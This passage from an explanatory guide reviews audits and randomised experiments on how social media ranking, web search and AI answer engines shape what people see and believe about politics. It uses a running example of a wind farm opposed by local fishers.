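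Suppose a platform has 60 right-wing users and 40 left-wing users. A chronological feed shows each user ten tweets from right-wing politicians and ten from left-wing ones. A ranked feed shows each user fifteen from their own side and eight from the other. Under ranking, views of right-wing politicians' tweets rise from 1,000 to 60 × 15 + 40 × 8 = 1,220, a gain of 22%, while views of left-wing politicians' tweets rise from 1,000 to 40 × 15 + 60 × 8 = 1,080, a gain of 8%.

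Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this kind of effect in a simulation. They trained a model on donated Twitter data to predict likes and retweets, then used it to rank tweets for 6,363 French accounts over 15 days in March 2023. Averaged over all users, tweets by far-right members of parliament appeared 69.6% more often than in chronological feeds. Within each political group, the ranking mostly raised the visibility of politicians its members already agreed with. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from communist members and 30.8% fewer from the centrist party LREM.

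One exception was that far-left users also saw more from some far-right politicians, about twice as much in one part of the scale. This seems to be because both groups are hostile to elites, which a left–right scale doesn't capture.

The choice of measure could reverse a result. Huszár's team had counted how many people saw at least one tweet from a party. In the simulation, the number of far-left users who saw any tweets from the far-left party LFI fell by 9.7%, but their total views of its tweets rose by 34.4%, so the users who did see them saw more on average.

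None of this refutes the 2021 finding. The simulated platform used only likes and retweets, showed no posts from strangers and produced less amplification than Twitter's researchers had measured. Right-wing politicians on the real platform did gain more audience, and that may matter to their opponents whatever the reason. But we can't tell from the average whether Twitter boosted the right or boosted each user's own side.

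The Milli and Epstein audits compared feeds person by person instead. They reached different conclusions about whether ranked feeds favor people's own side, partly because one measured political party and the other measured values.

### Checks to make before trusting an audit

1. **Find the baseline.** "Users saw mostly their own side" says little without one.
2. **Compare the test accounts with real ones.** Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the accounts in one 2020 audit followed fewer than 60. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, the typical tweet in a ranked feed was 1.7 times as old as in a chronological feed for accounts that followed 10 to 100 others. With realistic numbers it was almost six times as old.
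3. **Check that the system learned the profile.** In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched partisan election videos and TikTok barely personalised their feeds. Had the researchers stopped there, they could have reported that TikTok doesn't personalise politics.
4. **Count the failures.** Only 323 of the 567 runs in the TikTok election audit were usable, and the Texas accounts lost their connection for a stretch of July and August. Failures matter most if they affect one side or one period more than another.
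5. **Ask how much of the content has a label.** The same audit could classify only videos with English transcripts, about 23% of the different videos it collected. The team compared these with a sample of the others and found a similar partisan split, which is the right check to make.
6. **Look for results by group** as well as overall, and for both the number of people reached and the number of views.
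7. **Note the date, the country and the device.** A desktop audit of YouTube in 2023 doesn't describe the phone app in 2026.
8. **See who could repeat it.** A company's study may be accurate, but it deserves more confidence once somebody without a stake has reproduced it.

### Is the filter bubble mostly selective exposure?

Selective exposure is people's own tendency to choose material they agree with. The media scholar Axel Bruns, among others, thinks fears about algorithms are exaggerated. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues summarise this view as holding that people's information remains broader than critics feared because they can look for other sources and meet dissent through their social networks. Peter Dahlgren, who compared the two ideas in a 2021 review, adds that people seek out material they agree with more than they avoid material they disagree with.

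The sceptics have a good deal of evidence. Besides the paired bots, Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite long-running records of what people watch on YouTube. On average, viewing of radical content didn't increase over time or during a session, and it closely matched what the same people read on other sites. That match would be surprising if YouTube's recommender were creating the taste, because YouTube doesn't control those sites. They also cite research finding that when the right-wing network Parler closed, its users replaced its conspiracy content with similar material from elsewhere. *Filter bubbles*, an encyclopedia entry by Miotto, Wan and Votta (2025), also describes evidence that casts doubt on whether filter bubbles exist and how much they matter.

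One reply is that ranking can still do harm when people have strong preferences. The Meta experiment changed what people saw without changing who they were, and the TikTok accounts were shown different political content even though they made no choices after their training. Even if choice matters more on average, the company can change its ranking much faster than anyone can change people's preferences.

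These audits can also miss the long-term effects of recommendations. The TikTok accounts ran for a week, and the YouTube bots started from histories that years of recommendations might already have shaped. If a platform suggests accounts in a user's first month and she still follows them five years later, an audit will count what she sees from them as her own choice.

For rare perspectives, the most important reply is that people can't choose or avoid something they never come across. Nearly all of this research measures whether Democrats and Republicans see each other's views. Both parties have plenty of posts and millions of followers, so a determined reader will find them on any platform. The fishers have neither, and if retrieval never picks their post, a reader's preference for agreeable news plays no part in whether they see it. A study that sorts posts into left and right won't show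 that the post is missing.

People's own choices look like a bigger cause than the system for party politics on YouTube and for conservatives' clicks on Facebook in 2015. Nobody has done the equivalent study for viewpoints that few people hold. A platform could do much of it with fairly little effort by giving a random group of new users no suggestions about whom to follow, without changing how their feeds are ranked. After a year, it could compare the viewpoints they follow with those followed by everyone else who joined in the same month.

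## Testing whether a changed feed changes opinions

A feed can lean further to one side without changing its readers' opinions. Comparing people who use different feeds doesn't show whether a feed changed their opinions, because people with different opinions may choose different feeds. Researchers therefore run randomised experiments. They assign people to groups at random, change the feed in one group, and later ask both groups the same questions.

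### Designing the test

The editors of a regional news app that has rarely shown readers the fishers' side of the wind farm debate might want to know whether showing it would change readers' opinions of the wind farm.

The editors first need to choose a treatment, which is the change they will make to the feed. Showing the newest articles first would bring in some of the fishers' articles, but it would also change the topics and the tone, so the editors couldn't tell which change mattered. Adding one fishers' article a day would test the viewpoint more cleanly, but the change may be too small to have any effect. Either way, they should record what both groups saw, in case readers scroll past the new articles.

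Some readers won't comply, and may switch back to the old feed or read the news elsewhere. The editors should still compare all readers by the group they were assigned to, because readers who put up with an annoying feed differ from those who don't. This intention-to-treat comparison understates the effect on readers who did comply. The editors should also check whether more people drop out of one group than the other.

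How long an experiment should run depends on the claim it tests. A week-long experiment can show how people react to a run of articles, but not how years of one-sided reading affect them.

A changed feed could alter readers' views of the wind farm, make them feel more warmly towards its opponents, or teach them why the fishers object, and any of these can happen without the others. Researchers usually measure warmth with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between people's ratings of their own political side and the other side. The editors should name their main outcomes in advance, because testing ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, carries a 40% risk of at least one false alarm.

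### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of that size, called the power, at 80%.

For a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, n is 15.68 ÷ 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per arm. A difference that small would move someone in the middle of the range of opinion from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. It is still a realistic target, because Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, reduced affective polarisation by about that much in six months.

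Surveying people before the experiment greatly reduces the number needed for the test, because most of the variation in their answers existed before the feed changed. If answers to the first and last surveys have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, this factor is 0.36, and each arm needs about 6,300 people.

Poor compliance pushes the required sample size back up. If 15% of each arm actually use the other arm's feed, the share of people using a given feed differs by only 70 percentage points between the arms, so an effect of 0.03 shows up as 0.021. Detecting that takes twice as many people. These figures also cover only people who finish, so if a fifth drop out, the editors have to recruit a quarter more.

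### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

During the 2020 US election, a team of academics and Meta employees ran several large experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Few researchers can recruit on this scale without a platform's help.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a newest-first feed from late September to late December. About 40,000 people volunteered across the two platforms, according to ABS-CBN News' *Facebook's algorithm doesn't alter people's beliefs*. Users with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

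In another experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, some got a feed without reshared posts for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They saw much less political news and ended up knowing less about the news. Again, the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political opinions.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the filter bubble debate. For three months, Facebook demoted all content from friends, pages and groups on the user's political side. The final sample was 23,377 people.

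| Source of the posts people saw | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| User's own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Posts from politically mixed sources, not from the other side, replaced most of the like-minded posts that users lost. Users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

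The researchers measured eight main attitudes, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of them. For affective polarisation, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect in its sample was 0.019. The formula above gives this figure for about 11,700 people per arm and a correlation of about 0.85 between the predictions from earlier surveys and the final answers.

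So the experiment was large enough, but the treatment may have been too weak. The average user saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If about 7% of the 51 missing posts were political, the typical share on Facebook, the treatment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day.

Two more results from the project came out in 2026. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), removing political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election had no detectable effects. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut about 70% of what users saw from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. This didn't measurably change attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of such content. But the cut removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical Facebook user saw each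 day, as Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

### Meta's emergency measures

While these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect of these changes in a separate Meta dataset. From election day until early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%.

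This matters most for the chronological feed study, which reported that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed alone, the gap without those changes would have been about 22%. The correction is probably smaller, since the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment. Outsiders can't calculate it because Meta hasn't published when most of the changes took effect or what each one did.

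The random assignment is still valid, because both groups went through the same weeks. But the control group did not see Facebook's usual feed. The null results on attitudes come from altering a feed that Meta was already cleaning up, and the usual ranking might have had a larger effect. Bagchi and colleagues note that Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system could give different results.

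The argument later turned to the researchers' independence. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes, and that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers produce findings that others can't replicate. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, who took part in the project, strongly reject the charge that they gave Meta control over how variables were coded. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, and Meta had agreed that it couldn't block publication. But Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

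The critics are right that the papers should have described the emergency changes. Their objection limits what the null results can show, but it isn't evidence that the usual ranking changes opinions.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments altered the feeds of people who had mostly used ranked feeds for years. If ranking had already changed their opinions, switching it off might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because some X users had already switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one.

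The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, without X's involvement. They randomly assigned each person to the chronological or the ranked feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the ranked one, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. About 85% said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

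The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of and engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
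| All policy and news opinions together | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events to the right. All the effects in that column are statistically significant except the last. In raw figures, 25% of those who switched it on thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switchers were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

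None of the effects of switching off is statistically significant, though a real effect can miss significance by chance. The combined figure for all opinions is stronger evidence of an asymmetry. If switching off had fully reversed the effect of switching on, that figure would have been about −0.12. It was +0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so a full reversal is very unlikely.

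This is probably because people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. In 2023, X's algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, the researchers checked what these people would see if they went back to the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points, or 60%, higher than for people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before. Audits that use a chronological feed as the baseline can therefore understate the algorithm's influence.

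The evidence is weaker for this explanation than for the shift in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and they didn't randomise whom anyone followed. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one, perhaps because they care more about control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

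The size of the shift is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for all opinions together runs from 0.04 to 0.21. With about 600 people per arm, the formula gives a smallest reliably detectable effect of 0.16 before any adjustment for earlier answers. Experiments this small tend to overestimate the effects they find. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The experiment covered one platform in one summer, and the direction of the shift could differ elsewhere.

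Party loyalty and affective polarisation didn't change. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

### Moving hostile posts

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the number of hostile political posts. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025.

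The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's For You feed and had a language model check the political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, opposition to working with it, and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days without changes, the extension altered the treated participants' feeds for seven days. In one trial of 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other trial, of 529 people, it added hostile posts from the participant's own side and raised exposure by 23%.

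Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. The researchers estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation. Anger and sadness also moved in the expected direction while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards.

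Few participants could have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X. The two trials also support each other, because demoting posts and adding them had opposite effects. But both results only just reached significance, and the interval for the warmer feelings runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Adding about 11 posts a day also had as large an effect as demoting about 85, which is odd. Added posts may be more noticeable than missing ones, or the similarity may be chance. The researchers measured feelings the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

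### Showing people the other side

A common proposal for countering filter bubbles is to show people more content from the other side. Two well-known experiments tried this, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to follow a Twitter bot for a month. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative in their policy views. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

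For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy recruited more than 37,000 Facebook users and randomly offered them subscriptions to up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets. People offered outlets from the other side came to feel a little less negative about that side, but their political opinions didn't detectably change. Levy estimated that a feed with equal amounts of news from both sides would narrow the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other party by almost four degrees. He also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from the other side's outlets, even after they had subscribed.

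The experiments measured different things, and someone can become more convinced that her party is right about taxes while disliking the other party less. The material also differed. Bail's bots reposted many partisan politicians, while Levy's participants could choose which of the news outlets to accept.

Liu and colleagues tested recommendations instead of subscriptions in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and ran four experiments with almost 9,000 people. They made the recommendations either balanced or slanted to one side and let people choose what to watch. Even strong slants had little effect on opinions about policy. This is good evidence that a session of one-sided recommendations doesn't radicalise an ordinary viewer, but it can't rule out an effect that builds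 up over years.

### Why the results are compatible

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Policy views | Feelings about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest first | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Moved right | No detectable change |
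| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down or up | 7 days | Not a main outcome | Warmer or colder |
| Bail and colleagues | Bot from the other side | 1 month | Republicans moved right | Not a main outcome |
| Levy | News from the other side | About 2 months | No detectable change | Slightly less negative |
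| Liu and colleagues | Slanted video recommendations | One session | Little change | Not a main outcome |

Nyhan's and Piccardi's experiments both tried to make feeds less polarising, but only Piccardi's changed how people felt. Nyhan's treatment demoted like-minded sources whatever they posted, and uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Piccardi's treatment removed nearly all the hostile political posts from feeds that had many of them. The two studies define hostility differently, but Piccardi's treatment removed much more of it under any definition. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi similarly argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect.

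Gauthier's result for switching the algorithmic feed off agrees with the Meta result for the chronological feed. Only the effect of switching it on is new, since the Meta experiments didn't test that. X's ranking left affective polarisation unchanged, while Piccardi could move it on the same platform a year later. Both results can hold because switching feeds changes how much hostility people see far less than removing almost all of it does. Switching also changes many other things, including how much news and entertainment people see.

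The direction of a shift in opinion doesn't show what caused it. Republicans in Bail's experiment became more conservative after seeing liberal posts, and so did users in Gauthier's experiment after seeing more conservative posts.

### Reading a null result

"No detectable effect" means that any effect was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. A larger sample makes smaller effects detectable. With 500 people per arm and no earlier survey, the margin of error is about 0.12 standard deviations, so a null result is compatible with an effect as large as the one Gauthier found. With 17,400 per arm, the margin is 0.02. A report of a null result should therefore state how large an effect the experiment can rule out, as Nyhan and colleagues did.

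Even a precise null result describes only the average effect. An average shift of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved very slightly, or that 3% of people moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't move. Nyhan's team tested 272 subgroup effects and found none that were significant, which makes large effects on common types of user unlikely. Effects on small groups with unusual feeds are harder to rule out.

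The effect on one person may also differ from the effect on a society. The economist Tom Cunningham, who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, points out that the Meta experiments changed individual users' feeds but not those of their friends and family. They also lasted only weeks, whereas people use social media for years. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, he guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, just too small for them to detect, could then mean a total of 0.3 to 0.6. That would be a large part of the growth in American affective polarisation, which has risen by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years.

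Cunningham's multiplier is a rough guess, and it shows only that the null results are consistent with a large effect. He doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries haven't seen a similar increase.

The bigger limitation for studying a missing viewpoint is that the researchers' main outcomes were mostly opinions on national politics and feelings about the two parties. Removing reshared posts lowered people's knowledge of the news without detectably changing their opinions, so a feed can leave people less informed even when their politics stay the same. In the wind farm experiment, readers might see the fishers' articles for three months and still support the project as strongly as before. The editors would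 then miss the main benefit unless they also asked readers to explain why the fishers object.

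## Checking web search and AI answers

A reader who wants to know why the fishers object to the wind farm can look it up. She has more control over a search engine than over a feed because she chooses the query, but her wording also affects which views she finds. An evaluator therefore has to separate the effects of the query, the user's account and location, the ranking, and, increasingly, the AI-written answer above the results.

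### Setting up the test

The test should use queries that people type. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, entered political topics into Google and collected the questions it listed under "People Also Ask". The evaluator can then write a neutral version of each query ("offshore wind farm fishing"), versions that lean each way ("offshore wind benefits", "offshore wind harm to fishing"), and a full question, since questions trigger AI answers far more often than keywords do.

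Next, the evaluator should vary the account and the place, one at a time. *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines* (2019) notes that earlier audits consistently found location was an important cause of differences in results, though more for some kinds of query than others. For the wind farm, the evaluator should search from both the nearest fishing port and the capital.

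Identical searches can also return different results, because the company updates its index or tries out a new ranking on some users. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues measured this noise by running a duplicate of one account in every experiment. If results differ by 20% between the port and the capital, but by 8% between two identical accounts in the capital, location explains only the other 12 percentage points. Pariser compared two friends' searches for "Egypt" without such a control.

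Hannák's team also ran each search from all accounts at the same moment and sent them to the same data centre. They waited 11 minutes between queries because, in 2012, one Google search could affect another made within ten minutes. For example, someone who searched for "test" and then "touring" got results about Turing tests.

Finally, the evaluator labels each of the top ten results by the position it takes and the reason it gives, and weights it by 1 divided by its rank, as before. The first result gets 34% of the total weight. If the only page giving the fishers' reasons is ninth, their view has 10% of the results but under 4% of the weight, compared with 17% if that page were second.

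### Why position matters

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, cite research finding that over 97% of clicks go to the first page of results. Kirsten's team cites studies in which people often looked no further than the top three results. Clicks alone can't show that position itself matters, because search engines try to put the most useful pages first. But *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that ranking mattered more than familiarity with the outlet when people chose news on Google.

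The order of results may also affect opinions. Laboratory experiments suggest that politically biased rankings can influence people's political views, according to *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock results pages on four debated health topics to 2,004 people. Some pages had an AI summary stressing either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle.

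People who saw a summary moved towards its stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with people who saw none. Moving a summary about harms from the middle of the page to the top added 0.17 standard deviations. The gain for summaries about benefits was 0.10, which wasn't statistically significant. Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Overall, position mattered less than whether there was a summary at all. The researchers measured attitudes straight after people saw the page, so the effect may fade.

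### How much Google personalised its results

In 2012 and 2013, Hannák and colleagues had 200 Google users and 100 Bing users run the same 80 searches, and compared their results with those of fresh accounts. After subtracting noise, they attributed differences in 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's to personalisation. For Google, that is a little over one result on a page of ten, usually a lower one.

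Much of the personalisation in search results had nothing to do with opinions. "Gap" and "home depot" were among the most personalised Google queries, and people who searched for them got different branches of the shops. But "human rights" was also among the most personalised queries on Google, as were "abortion" and "tax cuts" on Bing.

To find the causes, the researchers built accounts that differed in traits such as age, sex, income and browsing history. Only being logged in and the location of the user's internet address measurably changed the results. This is good evidence against a strong filter bubble in Google Search at that time. However, invented accounts have thinner histories than real ones, both companies have changed their systems since, and the study counted differences in links without labelling the links' viewpoints.

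### What people saw and what they clicked

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure*, by Ronald Robertson and colleagues, is an early version of a paper that *Nature* published in 2023. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The extension recorded over 105,000 results pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,000 from 459 people in 2020. The researchers scored each news site on the −1 to 1 scale of partisan sharing described earlier, and gave more weight to sites near the top of the page.

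The table shows the gap between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in all the news people visited was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them. In 2020, the gap in Google's results was about the same as the difference between the scores of *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. The small gap in these results largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's queries and demographic traits. *Search engine effects on news consumption* similarly reports that news sites drew more politically mixed audiences through Google than through visits that didn't involve it.

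These findings are about whether different people see different results. If Google showed everybody the same ten mainstream articles in favour of the wind farm, the gap would be zero even though nobody would see the fishers' case. Adjusting for the queries people type also leaves out one of the main ways a search can become narrow.

### How people's own words narrow a search

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined search queries across 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Most people didn't seem to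 do this on purpose. In a similar study about food and drink, only 8% said they had chosen a term to confirm their belief.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy differed by 1.39 standard deviations. Across the other five topics, the difference ranged from 0.29 to 1.08. To check that the phrase itself wasn't responsible, the researchers gave people in another group different phrases about caffeine but showed everyone in it the same results, and their beliefs didn't differ.

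The effect even extended to which drink people chose. Of the Dutch students assigned to search for caffeine's benefits, 52% took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

These are large effects, but most people don't write such one-sided queries. In a study of 751 people, the coefficient linking their beliefs about caffeine before and after searching was 0.64 when they chose their own search terms, and 0.55 when everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". The direction of people's own terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%, so people mostly kept their earlier beliefs for other reasons.

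Asking people to search a second time didn't help, but asking them beforehand to imagine the opposite search roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Changing the results also worked, and it required no effort from the user. In one experiment, the search engine alternated results for the person's own term with results for the balanced term, and people ended up with more favourable beliefs about caffeine. They didn't rate the broader results as significantly less useful or relevant.

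Leung and Urminsky conclude that broader results encourage people to update their beliefs. The 751-person study supports this most directly, because it compared beliefs before and after the search. The experiments with altered results mainly show that broader results lead to different beliefs, which may not be more accurate. Leung told Biz New Orleans (*Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*) that the team still needs to find out when broadening results might expose people to more inaccurate content.

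### Where an AI answer loses a view

An AI answer engine typically retrieves pages, selects some of them as sources, and has a language model write a summary. A view can disappear at each step. Suppose the engine retrieves twenty pages about the wind farm, two of them by fishers. It cites eight pages, including one of the fishers', and the summary mentions that "some local groups have concerns". A count of sources would include the fishers even though the summary leaves out their reasons.

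An evaluator should therefore label the viewpoints in both the cited pages and the answer's sentences. Outsiders usually can't see the pages the engine retrieved but didn't cite, so ordinary search results for the same query are the most practical baseline.

How often these answers appear depends heavily on the query. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Google placed an AI Overview, a summary written by a version of its Gemini model, above the results for 13.7% of all the searches and 7.5% of those about politics. Grossman and colleagues got an overview for 93.8% of political queries in December 2025. The two results are consistent, because Grossman's team found overviews for only 8.1% of trending queries. Trending searches are mostly short phrases, and in the 2026 study questions triggered an overview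 64.7% of the time and other searches 9.5% of the time. A person who asks Google whether the wind farm will harm fishing is much more likely to get a written answer than one who types the wind farm's name.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a randomised experiment in which AI overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. A page missing from the overview may therefore lose readers even if its rank hasn't changed.

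### Which sources the answers cite

The table compares the sources of AI answers with Google's ordinary results. The September 2025 figures come from Kirsten's team, the December ones from Grossman's and the 2026 ones from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery. Overlap ranges from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical lists).

| System | Date | Sources per answer | Match with ordinary results |
|---|---|---|---|
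| AI Overviews | September 2025 | 9 | 53% of cited sites outside the top ten |
| AI Overviews | December 2025 | 9.2 | Overlap of 0.18 |
| AI Overviews | March–April 2026 | 8 | 30% of cited sites not on the first page |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | December 2025 | 9.7 | Overlap of 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, always searching | September 2025 | 4 | Less than for AI Overviews |
| GPT-4o, search optional | September 2025 | Fewer than 1 | Almost none |

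An overlap of 0.18 means the two lists, each of about nine pages, share fewer than three. The 2026 figure looks like a closer match partly because that study compared the citations with every link on the first page, about 32 per search, instead of ten. AI systems also differ from one another. The overlap between AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both Google products, was only 0.11. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) likewise found little overlap with Google's top ten for GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity Sonar Pro, though it used consumer queries such as requests for the most reliable smartphones.

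AI Overviews could widen the choice of sources. In the spring 2026 data, the five most-cited sites received 20% of the citations in AI Overviews, while the top five sites in the first-page results had 47% of the links. But concentration varies by company. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared Chinese-language overviews on the two search engines. Baidu's citations were more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.895 compared with Google's 0.500, and a single site supplied 27.1% of Baidu's citations.

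Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to cite sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though Google could still use their content. If the local newspaper that covers the fishers blocks the crawler, its reporting may be missing from the AI answers but still appear in the ordinary results.

The studies reached different conclusions about source quality. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery gave the cited sites a higher average credibility score than the first-page results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but Grossman's team found that AI systems relied on less credible sources for sensitive queries. Both could be right because the query sets differ, though even credible sources can be one-sided.

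### More sources, but one answer

Kirsten's team checked whether more varied sources led to more varied content. They had software list the main ideas found across all the systems' responses to a query, then calculated the share of those ideas that each system covered. Google's ordinary results and Gemini 2.5 Flash both averaged 78%, and GPT-4o with optional search averaged 71%. So drawing on pages from further down the rankings didn't give readers more ideas. For the queries, many of which were ambiguous, where the systems agreed least, the ordinary results covered 67% of the ideas and AI Overviews covered 55%.

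The team also asked questions that allowed only a yes, a no or a mixed answer. All ten of Google's ordinary results fell into one category for just 16% of these questions. The AI systems gave one answer each time, and 74% of those answers were a plain yes or no. Many of the questions were factual, such as whether two Spanish regions share a border, and people want a single answer to those. For a contested question, a single answer can hide a disagreement that a list of links would show.

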